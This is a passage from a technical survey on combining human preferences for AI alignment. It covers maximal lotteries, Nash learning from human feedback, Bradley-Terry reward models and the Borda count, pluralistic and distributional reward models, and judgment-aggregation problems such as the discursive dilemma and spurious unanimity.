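Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair ties, the lottery puts all its probability on one response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, it spreads its probability over at least three responses. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the fourth gets all the probability.

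*Nash learning from human feedback* turns this idea into a training method. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It gives no score to a response on its own, so it can represent a cycle.
2. Have the policy write one response and an opponent write another. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting policy.
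3. Use the predicted chance that people prefer the policy's response as the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.
4. Repeat until neither side can improve, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the result is a maximal lottery. They also trained a model with a related method on their simulated colour votes, and it nearly always answered blue, whether or not green was an option. On the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on green. These results confirm the theory for one-word answers and simulated voters, but open-ended answers from real raters would be a much harder test.

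### What the mixture preserves

Halpern and colleagues write that when majorities form a cycle, the lottery's mixture of answers "records the unresolved disagreement". The lottery does not preserve disagreement when a minority simply loses. If six raters prefer one answer about ibuprofen and four prefer the other, it gives the first answer a probability of 1.

Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't match the shares of people who support each option. Suppose raters rank the colours as follows:

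| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | Red, blue, green |
| 30% | Blue, green, red |
| 30% | Green, red, blue |
| 10% | Red, green, blue |

Red beats blue by 70 to 30, blue beats green by 60 to 40, and green beats red by 60 to 40. In a three-way cycle like this, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Green therefore gets 50%, and red and blue get 25% each, although 40% of people rank red first and only 30% rank green first. Blue is the only colour that beats green, and red's large win over blue makes blue a risky choice in the game, which helps green.

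*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves a more general result. If a method transforms the preference probabilities before using them as payoffs, no smooth transformation can make the policy match the distribution of preferences exactly.

Small changes in who votes can also have large effects. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of users and three AI models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Within each group, every majority is 80 to 20. If English speakers cast 49% of the votes, the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of about 49.5% each, but if they cast 51%, it always picks model 1.

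Munos and colleagues presented gradual change as an advantage of their method. In their example, a small change in the population shifts the Nash mixture slightly but makes standard RLHF switch from one response to another. The mixture does change gradually while majority preferences form a cycle, but it can still jump when a Condorcet winner replaces the cycle.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate in whichever group it serves worst. They tested it on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), divided into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery split its weight among four models and gave the worst-served group a better result. To use this method, a developer needs to know which group each vote came from.

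Maximal lotteries also offer only partial protection against irrelevant alternatives. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say these lotteries satisfy independence in a probabilistic sense, and adding green leaves blue the winner in the colour example. But *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a case where two of three voters prefer option 1 to option 2, so option 2 has a probability of 0. Adding a third option creates a cycle and raises option 2's probability to one third, even though each voter still ranks the first two options the same way.

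### Choosing a voting rule through the loss function

A developer who wants to keep an ordinary reward model can try to change the voting rule by changing the loss, the formula that training minimises. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed losses in *Differential Voting* to imitate Copeland and a third rule, Kemeny, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. In the colour example, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts four votes. Red, blue, green contradicts five, and red, green, blue contradicts six, so Kemeny ranks blue first.

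The standard loss for one vote is ln(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. This loss keeps growing as the model gets a vote more badly wrong, from about 5 at *d* = −5 to about 10 at *d* = −10. The Soft Kemeny loss is 1/(1 + e^(*d*/*t*)), which never exceeds 1, and a smaller *t* makes its curve steeper. With *t* = 0.1, it is about 0.01 at *d* = 0.5 and about 0.99 at *d* = −0.5. The total loss is then close to the number of votes that the scores contradict, which the Kemeny rule minimises.

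An and colleagues prove that as *t* approaches zero, the best-fitting scores give the Kemeny ranking, provided the model can represent it. But a small *t* can make training harder. When the model is confidently wrong about a vote, the loss barely changes with the scores, so that vote does little to correct them.

The evidence for the Soft Copeland loss is weaker. This loss also levels off at both ends, with an added penalty on large score differences. The proof shows that it finds the majority's choice for a single pair, but the standard loss does that too. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the loss becomes a fixed amount for each vote the ranking contradicts, so it should produce the Kemeny ranking rather than the Copeland one.

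In simulations with five to nine options, the Soft Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority, but was less reliable near ties. When there is a Condorcet winner, Copeland and Kemeny both pick it, so success in those cases doesn't show which rule the loss follows. The standard loss often missed the Condorcet winner in the simulations, so changing the loss can change the winner.

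These simulations gave each option its own adjustable score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the response, so changing one score also changes others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that, as a result, the model can violate even unanimity, the requirement to rank X above Y if every voter prefers X.

In Hollender and Kraiczy's main example, two groups of voters disagree about every pair of responses except one, and the two responses in that pair are nearly identical. Ranking the unanimous pair wrongly barely increases the loss, so a model with limited flexibility does so to fit the disputed pairs better. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen with polynomial scoring formulas of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. The polynomial result covers the standard loss and many similar ones, but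 not the Soft Kemeny and Soft Copeland losses, which are not convex.

They also find that, for simple linear reward models, the choice of comparisons can restore unanimity under idealised conditions in which the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. Even then, the scores can contradict the majority.

### Letting raters accept more than one answer

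All these rules start from judgments about which response is better. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked people in Malaysia whether each response was acceptable. They chose Malaysia because people there may have different but legitimate views on the same question. For instance, they may date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

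The final data came from 20 participants and 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. Each prompt had three AI-written responses, and three participants judged each one. They could accept any number of responses, including none, and wrote a short justification for each rating.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more of the three raters. Picking one winner for these prompts would discard at least one response with majority support. On a prompt about workplace solidarity with Gaza, all three raters accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

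The 79% that Chua and colleagues interpret as evidence of a hidden consensus is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each participant had instead accepted responses at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The justifications are better evidence that people had reasons for accepting several responses, though the paper's main analysis quotes only a few examples.

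The study also suggests that picking a winner can exaggerate small differences. The first response had majority support on 79 prompts and the third on 73, but the first won on 57 prompts and the third on only 14. The gap in wins depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the prompts had a tie for first place.

The sample was small, and Chua and colleagues don't claim that it represents Malaysia. They also didn't train a model, so the study doesn't show whether discarding the other responses would make a chatbot worse. A reward model might discard less than their single-winner rule, because it scores every response and can give two acceptable ones similar scores.

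## Learned reward models

A reward model has to score even answers that no rater has seen, whereas a voting rule can rank only the options on the ballot. The model does this by learning from rated answers to predict which of any two answers people would choose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives every response a score *r* and converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

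P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. The higher-scoring response has a 60% chance of being preferred when the gap is 0.41 and a 90% chance when it is 2.2. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

The standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is again the chosen response's score minus the other response's score. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so minimising the total loss makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With only the two ibuprofen answers and a six-to-four split, the best fit is a score gap of 0.41, which reproduces the split exactly. With more responses, the model usually can't reproduce every split, because even three responses have three pairwise splits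 but only two independent gaps.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose a developer has unlimited data, compares every pair of responses equally often, and lets each response have any score. The fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda score. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two responses, *y* and *z*. Let *p* be the share of raters who prefer *y*, and *q* the share that the model predicts. Raising *y*'s score slightly changes the average loss on this pair at a rate of *q* − *p*.
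2. At the best fit, no small change to *y*'s score can reduce the total loss, so the differences *q* − *p* over all of *y*'s pairs add up to zero. The average win rate that the model predicts for *y* therefore equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. A response's predicted average win rate against the whole field rises with its score (counting a comparison with itself as half a win). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

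In the earlier colour example, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, which give these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The model's prediction for every pair is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel in each colour's average. Red's average win rate is 70%, blue's is 60% and green's is 20%, exactly as in the votes. The model also predicts that most people prefer red to blue, when most prefer blue.

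Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and other researchers later stated the full result about rankings.

The same proof shows why training on majority labels gives the Copeland rule instead. Every *p* becomes 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the share of head-to-head contests it wins. The scores may grow without limit, since no finite gap between two scores corresponds to a win probability of 100%, but a small penalty on large scores prevents this without changing the order.

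### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the Borda result to what they call hidden context. This is anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, how tired they are or which instructions they followed. They credit a 2014 paper by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal with similar results that did not consider hidden context.

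The main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Including the information could make users better off on average, but the reward model could still learn to favor answers that leave it out, because most users prefer them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each rater contributes to a response's Borda score only the share of alternatives that the rater thinks it beats. This share can't exceed 1, however much the rater benefits from the response. The fitted scores rank responses by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. But they can get this ranking wrong when a response matters a lot to some people and little to others, even if, in every pair, the majority favors the response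 with the higher average benefit.

Raters can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the colour example, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6. If blue's three supporters falsely say they prefer green to red, red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins.

### Scoring answers that nobody rated

To build a reward model, a developer typically takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers called features. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of these features.

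A vote on one answer changes the reward model's weights, and so changes the scores of many other answers. This lets the model score answers that nobody rated, but it also violates the Borda proof's assumption that each score can vary independently of the others.

A reward model can use only the differences between answers that its features capture. If two answers have the same features, they get the same score, even if raters clearly prefer one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from majority cycles and similar inconsistencies, which no single set of scores can match. More detailed features can expose these inconsistencies.

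In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, a medium number of features often gave the best total fit. This is probably due to limited data or imperfect training, because a more detailed model can always reproduce a coarser one's scores, so its best possible fit with unlimited data can't be worse.

### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores depend on the list of alternatives, so repetition in that list can change the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many versions of a few answers, with small changes in wording or order.

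Suppose the list in the colour example gains three more shades of blue. Raters split evenly between the shades and otherwise treat each one like the original blue. Red now loses to four blues instead of one, so its average win rate falls from 70% to 52%. Each blue averages 54%, down from 60% for the original, so blue overtakes red although nobody has changed their mind.

A reward-learning method is robust to near-duplicates if adding a near-duplicate of a response barely changes the existing scores and gives the new response nearly the same score as the original. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Ariel Procaccia and others that proved the standard method is not robust in this way and proposed a fix. The developer gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, then multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights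 of both responses. Four shades of blue would then share roughly the weight of the original blue, and red would lead again.

The guarantee assumes that raters' preferences change gradually with distance, so the measure of distance has to reflect what matters to them. For example, "You can take ibuprofen with this tablet" and "You can't take ibuprofen with this tablet" have almost the same wording but give opposite advice, so a measure that placed them close together would wrongly treat them as duplicates.

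Replacing the reward model with a maximal lottery would not fully solve the problem. Exact copies don't affect the lottery, but near-copies can, no matter how slightly they differ from the original.

### When a model overrules everyone

Bradley-Terry scores respect every unanimous preference when each response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Luise Ge and others, 2024) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss and many similar losses do not guarantee this when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features.

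Hollender and Kraiczy explain the cause using an example with only one rater. In the version below, the model scores answers on detail and warmth, and can give them any two weights whose squares add up to 1. The rater's own weights are 0.5 for detail and 1 for warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
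| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the model scores B higher. The best-fitting weights are about 1.00 for detail and 0.06 for warmth, because separating A clearly from the other two answers lowers the loss more than the small mistake about B and C raises it. The rater's own weights, scaled to the allowed size, rank every pair correctly but separate A less clearly, so their total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted weights.

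Disagreement between raters can limit the size of a reward model's weights even when the developer sets no limit. If some raters prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large gap between the two scores fits one group's votes badly, so the weights stay small. With small weights, the model mainly fits the comparisons that affect the loss most, which may not include a unanimous preference between two similar answers.

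Hollender and Kraiczy's proofs for more flexible models construct a special case for each size of model. They show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in a large reward model trained on real data.

### Two attempts at repair

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (October 2026) change the fitting method. They give each rated response its own adjustment on top of the weighted sum, then look for the smallest total adjustment that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order. A solution always exists, though if the majorities form a cycle, the method drops some majority pairs but never a unanimous one.

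The adjustments are no help with new answers, which have only the weighted sum. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second version that also penalises the weighted sum for each pair it gets wrong by itself. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements. Each trial used 500 groups and 2,000 statements:

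| Pairs in the wrong order | Ordinary Bradley-Terry with a weighted sum | New method, without adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All pairs | 17.51% | 1.39% |

These are large improvements, but Nasipuri and colleagues measured them on the same comparisons they used for fitting. With 768 features, the weights can easily fit quirks of the 2,000 statements. The figures don't show how well the method would rank new statements.

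Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. Their guarantee for weighted-sum models also extends to pairs outside the data. It requires the data to cover all directions of difference evenly, with differences of equal size.

If the size of the differences varies with direction, unanimity can fail again. A developer could fix this by rescaling every difference to the same length before training. Covering all directions evenly would be much harder, because no realistic dataset covers every direction among hundreds or thousands of features.

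The model can still contradict a majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should always follow one. If there are two types of rater, a model that always followed the majority would switch completely from one type's weights to the other's when the split moved from 51–49 to 49–51. A compromise between the two sets of weights may be better.

### Confident scores on divided pairs

A reward model should at least be less confident about pairs that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the individual votes they had released. They trained Bradley-Terry models, starting from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. Some models learned from the majority's choice for each pair and others from every rater's label. The results for MultiPref show the average probability that the model gave to whichever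 response it scored higher:

| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Raters diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Raters diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident about divided pairs as about agreed ones, and it was most confident where raters disagreed most strongly. Training on every label made the model less confident about everything but no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on every label was slightly more confident about agreed pairs (0.718) than divided ones (0.678).

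Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small gap in scores could identify the divided pairs. Given one strongly divided pair and one other pair from MultiPref, picking the pair with the smaller gap would find the divided one 46% of the time when the model was trained on majority labels and 44% when it was trained on every label, slightly worse than the 50% expected by chance.

The model could reproduce the six-to-four split exactly in the ibuprofen example because it had already seen votes on that pair. For a new pair, it has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree. With a single score per response, it can also represent disagreement only as a small gap between the scores, which is how it represents answers of equal quality too.

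AI judges had the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare answers from MultiPref directly, it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Adding a margin for agreement

One inexpensive way to preserve more of the spread in people's judgments is to require a larger gap between the scores of two responses when people are likely to agree on which is better. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had a language model vote ten times on each training pair. They converted the votes into a margin, from 0 for a five-to-five split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and changed the loss so that the preferred response had to outscore the other by more when the margin was larger.

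For testing, three people estimated how many out of ten others would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the other 44, it stayed at about 0.80. With so few pairs, the improvement could be due to chance. The margin also reflects how much a language model's repeated votes vary, which may differ from how much people disagree.

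### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a more direct method, distributional preference learning. The model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, for instance a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. The chance that someone prefers A to B is the chance that a random score from A's curve exceeds one from B's. If A's mean is 1 and B's is 0, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

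Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model received no labels showing which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores was explained by the text rather than by hidden context. The share was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness half, but 0.53 for one trained on both. The method had therefore detected the mixture of standards. The researchers also found that scoring responses cautiously when their range of predicted scores was wide made the reward model less likely to favor harmful ones.

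Detecting disagreement between individual raters proved harder. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether this method could tell divided pairs from others, it was right 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. It was also much worse than ordinary reward models at predicting which answer raters preferred. Their improved version also learned from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences. It identified divided pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as ordinary models. Another version, which predicted the distribution of raters' 1-to-5 scores, reached 65% on HelpSteer2, so all three did better than chance but were far from reliable.

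A wide range of scores doesn't show why they vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues count momentary noise as hidden context, so people who waver and people with firm opposing views can produce the same range. Their model also draws the scores for responses A and B independently, as if different people had judged each one. It therefore can't represent that someone who scores long answers highly will probably score short ones low.

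### Several reward models at once

A developer can also train a small set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set pairwise calibrated. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. The developer can train a separate policy on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to its weight.

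The error is the average squared difference between the raters' split and the reward models' split. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to one divided by the acceptable error, so halving the error at most roughly doubles the number. The set also doesn't need outliers, because removing models that disagree unusually often with the population has only a limited effect on the error. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for a single prompt whose splits are all known.

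Their practical method adds one reward model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the share of raters who chose each answer, instead of on the majority's choice.
2. Calculate how far the current set's split is from the raters' split on each pair.
3. Train another reward model to correct the remaining error, add it to the set and recalculate all the weights.
4. Stop when the error on new data no longer falls.

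On four datasets, three with human votes and one with scores from AI models, sets of two to four reward models had lower error on new prompts than any single ranking could achieve. The gains mostly levelled off at about six models. The reward models ranked responses differently from one another.

The comparison understates how well a single reward model can predict splits, because it treats the model as predicting 0% or 100% for every pair. That gives an error of 0.16 on a 60–40 split, but a Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% and have no error. The experiment shows that a few different rankings represent people better than one ranking does, but not that they predict splits better than one well-calibrated model.

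The reward models in a calibrated set also don't have to resemble any actual group of people. In the two earlier examples where every pair of colours tied, a set of two reward models could match either population's votes perfectly, but one such set would make green the compromise and another would make red the compromise. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't show which response people would pick from more than two, and that finding out would require rankings or choices among several responses.

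### Separate rewards for groups

A developer who knows something about the context of each verdict can also train a separate reward model for each group of verdicts. The experiment on the Anthropic dataset suggests that this can improve agreement with raters. A standard model trained only on the comparisons that raters had judged by helpfulness agreed with raters on 72.6% of new helpfulness comparisons. A model trained on both halves of the data agreed on only 68.2%, even though it had about twice as many training comparisons.

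The groups in that dataset followed two sets of instructions, which the developer had written and could keep apart. Groups of people are harder to separate. A developer can define them by age, country or politics, or can cluster raters who vote alike, as Chidambaram and colleagues do. Halpern and colleagues object that both approaches assume each group has stable preferences across topics. Raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very small groups may not provide enough data to train a model.

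A developer who learns a separate reward for each group must still decide which one to use when a user's group is unknown, or how to combine them if everyone gets the same chatbot. Even when people divide cleanly into groups, the rewards don't show why the groups' judgments differ.

### Asking a model how people would split

A developer who can't afford many votes per pair could ask a language model to predict them. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models that reason at length are better at this. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives, which were built on the same base models but had learned to reason on problems with checkable answers. Each model estimated what share of people would give a particular label when judging hate speech, emotions in online posts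 or the helpfulness of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2.

On items where at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the true split than the ordinary chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On a random sample of items, where most people agreed, they came closer in 62%. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped, but asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates on the divided items in 70% of comparisons.

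Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response focused on the written guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model's response took people's different backgrounds into account. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer may cause this. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

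Small models trained on thousands of human votes often did better than the prompted models. On the divided HelpSteer2 items, one of them missed the true split by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 20 to 29 points for the prompted models' averages. But every split in that set lay between one-third and two-thirds, so a model that always answered 50% would never miss by more than 17 points. The small model had learned roughly how divided people can be about chatbot answers, but not which answers divide them. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 items, its predictions had almost no correlation with how much raters disagreed (0.003), while the best prompted model had a correlation of 0.23.

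## Agreement on a verdict for incompatible reasons

Raters' reasons can matter even when a vote has a clear winner or is unanimous, because people can reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe, and three raters judge it:

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
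| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three majority positions are inconsistent when taken together, even though each rater's own judgments are consistent. The two raters who reject the answer each think the other's objection is mistaken.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts in the 1980s. A three-judge court may have to find a defendant liable if a contract was valid and the defendant breached it. One majority can find that the contract was valid and another that the defendant breached it, even though only one judge believes both. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

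*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) compares two ways of handling this. In premise-based voting, the group votes on each criterion and derives the verdict from the results, so here it accepts the answer. In conclusion-based voting, the group counts only the overall verdicts, so it rejects the answer. A developer who asks raters only for an overall verdict is using conclusion-based voting, which never produces a contradiction only because the group forms no collective view about accuracy or safety.

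List and Pettit proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two basic claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. It places three conditions on the rule that combines the judgments:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of individual judgments, provided each person's own judgments are rational.
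- **Anonymity.** Swapping the people around doesn't change the result.
- **Systematicity.** The group's view of a claim depends only on what the individuals think of that claim, and depends on it in the same way for every claim.

No rule that meets these conditions can always give a group position that is complete (the group takes a side on every claim), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts).

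The table above is enough to prove this for three people. "Accurate", "safe" and "not both accurate and safe" each have two supporters out of three, so the conditions require the group to treat all three claims alike. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting all three, because that commits the group to "inaccurate", "unsafe" and "both accurate and safe".

A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of the requirements. Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because the group votes on the criteria but not on the conclusion. Letting one person decide gives up anonymity. A group can also give up completeness by endorsing only claims with very high support. With three claims at issue, requiring more than two-thirds support guarantees consistency, but every claim in the example has exactly two-thirds support, so the group would take no position on any of them.

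### Which procedure finds the truth

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, asked which procedure is right more often when the question has a correct answer. In their model, every rater has the same chance of judging each criterion correctly, and all errors are independent. If half of all answers meet each criterion, a quarter are acceptable, and their formulas give these results:

| Raters | Each rater's accuracy per criterion | Right verdict, premise-based | Right verdict, conclusion-based | Right for the right reasons, premise-based | Right for the right reasons, conclusion-based |
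|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 73% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 89% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% | 96% | Under 1% |
| 101 | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A verdict is "right for the right reasons" when the majority is correct on each criterion or, under conclusion-based voting, when a majority of raters each judge both criteria correctly.

The third row shows how badly conclusion-based voting can fail. A rater who is right 60% of the time on each criterion has only a 36% chance of recognising that an acceptable answer meets both. Most raters therefore find fault with it, and a large panel almost always rejects it. The procedure is still right 75% of the time because three-quarters of the answers deserve rejection. This problem disappears in large panels once raters are right more than about 71% of the time on each criterion, since 0.71 squared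 is just over one half.

Conclusion-based voting has a small advantage in the first row because it benefits more from lucky mistakes. A rater who misses that an answer is unsafe, but wrongly thinks it is inaccurate, still votes correctly to reject it. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that this advantage can outweigh the others when the panel is small, the raters are not very accurate and few answers are acceptable. Premise-based voting did better in most other cases, and it was always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons.

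Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, thought the last comparison was unfair because it counted conclusion-based voting as wrong whenever no single set of judgments had an absolute majority. They instead compared premise-based voting with a rule that picks the most common complete set of judgments. They proved that premise-based voting is still more likely to get every judgment right than this rule, or any other procedure that doesn't favor particular findings in advance, as long as raters are right more than half the time. But the improvement over the most-common-set rule was often small.

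Raters can also manipulate premise-based voting, as Bovens and Rabinowicz point out. Rater 2, who finds the answer accurate but unsafe, could get it rejected by falsely calling it inaccurate.

The result can also depend on how finely the developer divides the criteria. Suppose an answer is safe if it either states a maximum dose or refers the user to a pharmacist. One rater thinks it does only the first, another thinks it does only the second, and a third thinks it does neither. If the raters vote on each part separately, the answer counts as unsafe, because two of the three vote no on each. But if they vote only on whether the answer is safe, it counts as safe, because two of the three think it does one or the other.

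The two procedures can conflict even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims. Every claim therefore has a two-to-one majority, and premise-based voting approves a pay sacrifice that all three workers oppose.

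The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2008) proved a similar impossibility result with a weaker condition than systematicity. He argued that the impossibility came from the requirement to respect every unanimous judgment, so this case may not be the decisive objection to premise-based voting that it appears to be. The three workers agree on the conclusion but not on any reason for it.

### Unanimous choices based on opposite beliefs

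Mongin had developed that idea in a paper he wrote in 1997 and published in a journal in 2015 as *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it.

Suppose a chatbot can either publish a summary of a disputed town plan (option A) or decline to discuss it (option B). Rater 1 supports the plan, and rater 2 opposes it. Let *E* be the event that the summary wins readers over to the plan. If *E* doesn't happen, the summary turns them against it. Option B is worth 0 to both raters, and option A has these values:

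| | Value of A if *E* happens | Value of A otherwise | Rater's belief in *E* | Expected value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +10 | −20 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |
| Rater 2 | −20 | +10 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |

Both raters choose A because each expects it to help their own side. If they both gave *E* a probability of 0.5, each would expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 from A and choose B.

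The developer sees two votes for A and none for B. If the raters reported their expected values as scores, the average would be +7. But whatever happens, one rater gains 10 and the other loses 20, so the average benefit is −5.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so each must be more than 83% sure that he will win. They agree to fight because their opposite beliefs about who will win offset their opposite wishes about who should.

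Belief disagreements cause a wider problem for the Pareto principle, which requires a society to respect every unanimous preference. Economists have known since 1979 that if people hold different beliefs, a society that follows this principle and maximises expected value generally has to adopt one person's beliefs or values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of result to a broader class of preferences.

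Gilboa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by weakening the principle. They require society to be indifferent between two options when every individual is, but only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that, under standard assumptions about expected value, this weaker principle holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of individual values and its beliefs are a weighted sum of individual beliefs. With equal weights, society gives *E* a probability of 0.5 and values option A at −5, so it chooses B.

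A single verdict combines what a rater expects to happen with how much they would like each outcome, so a developer using this method would need to ask raters about the two separately.

### How much weight such agreement deserves

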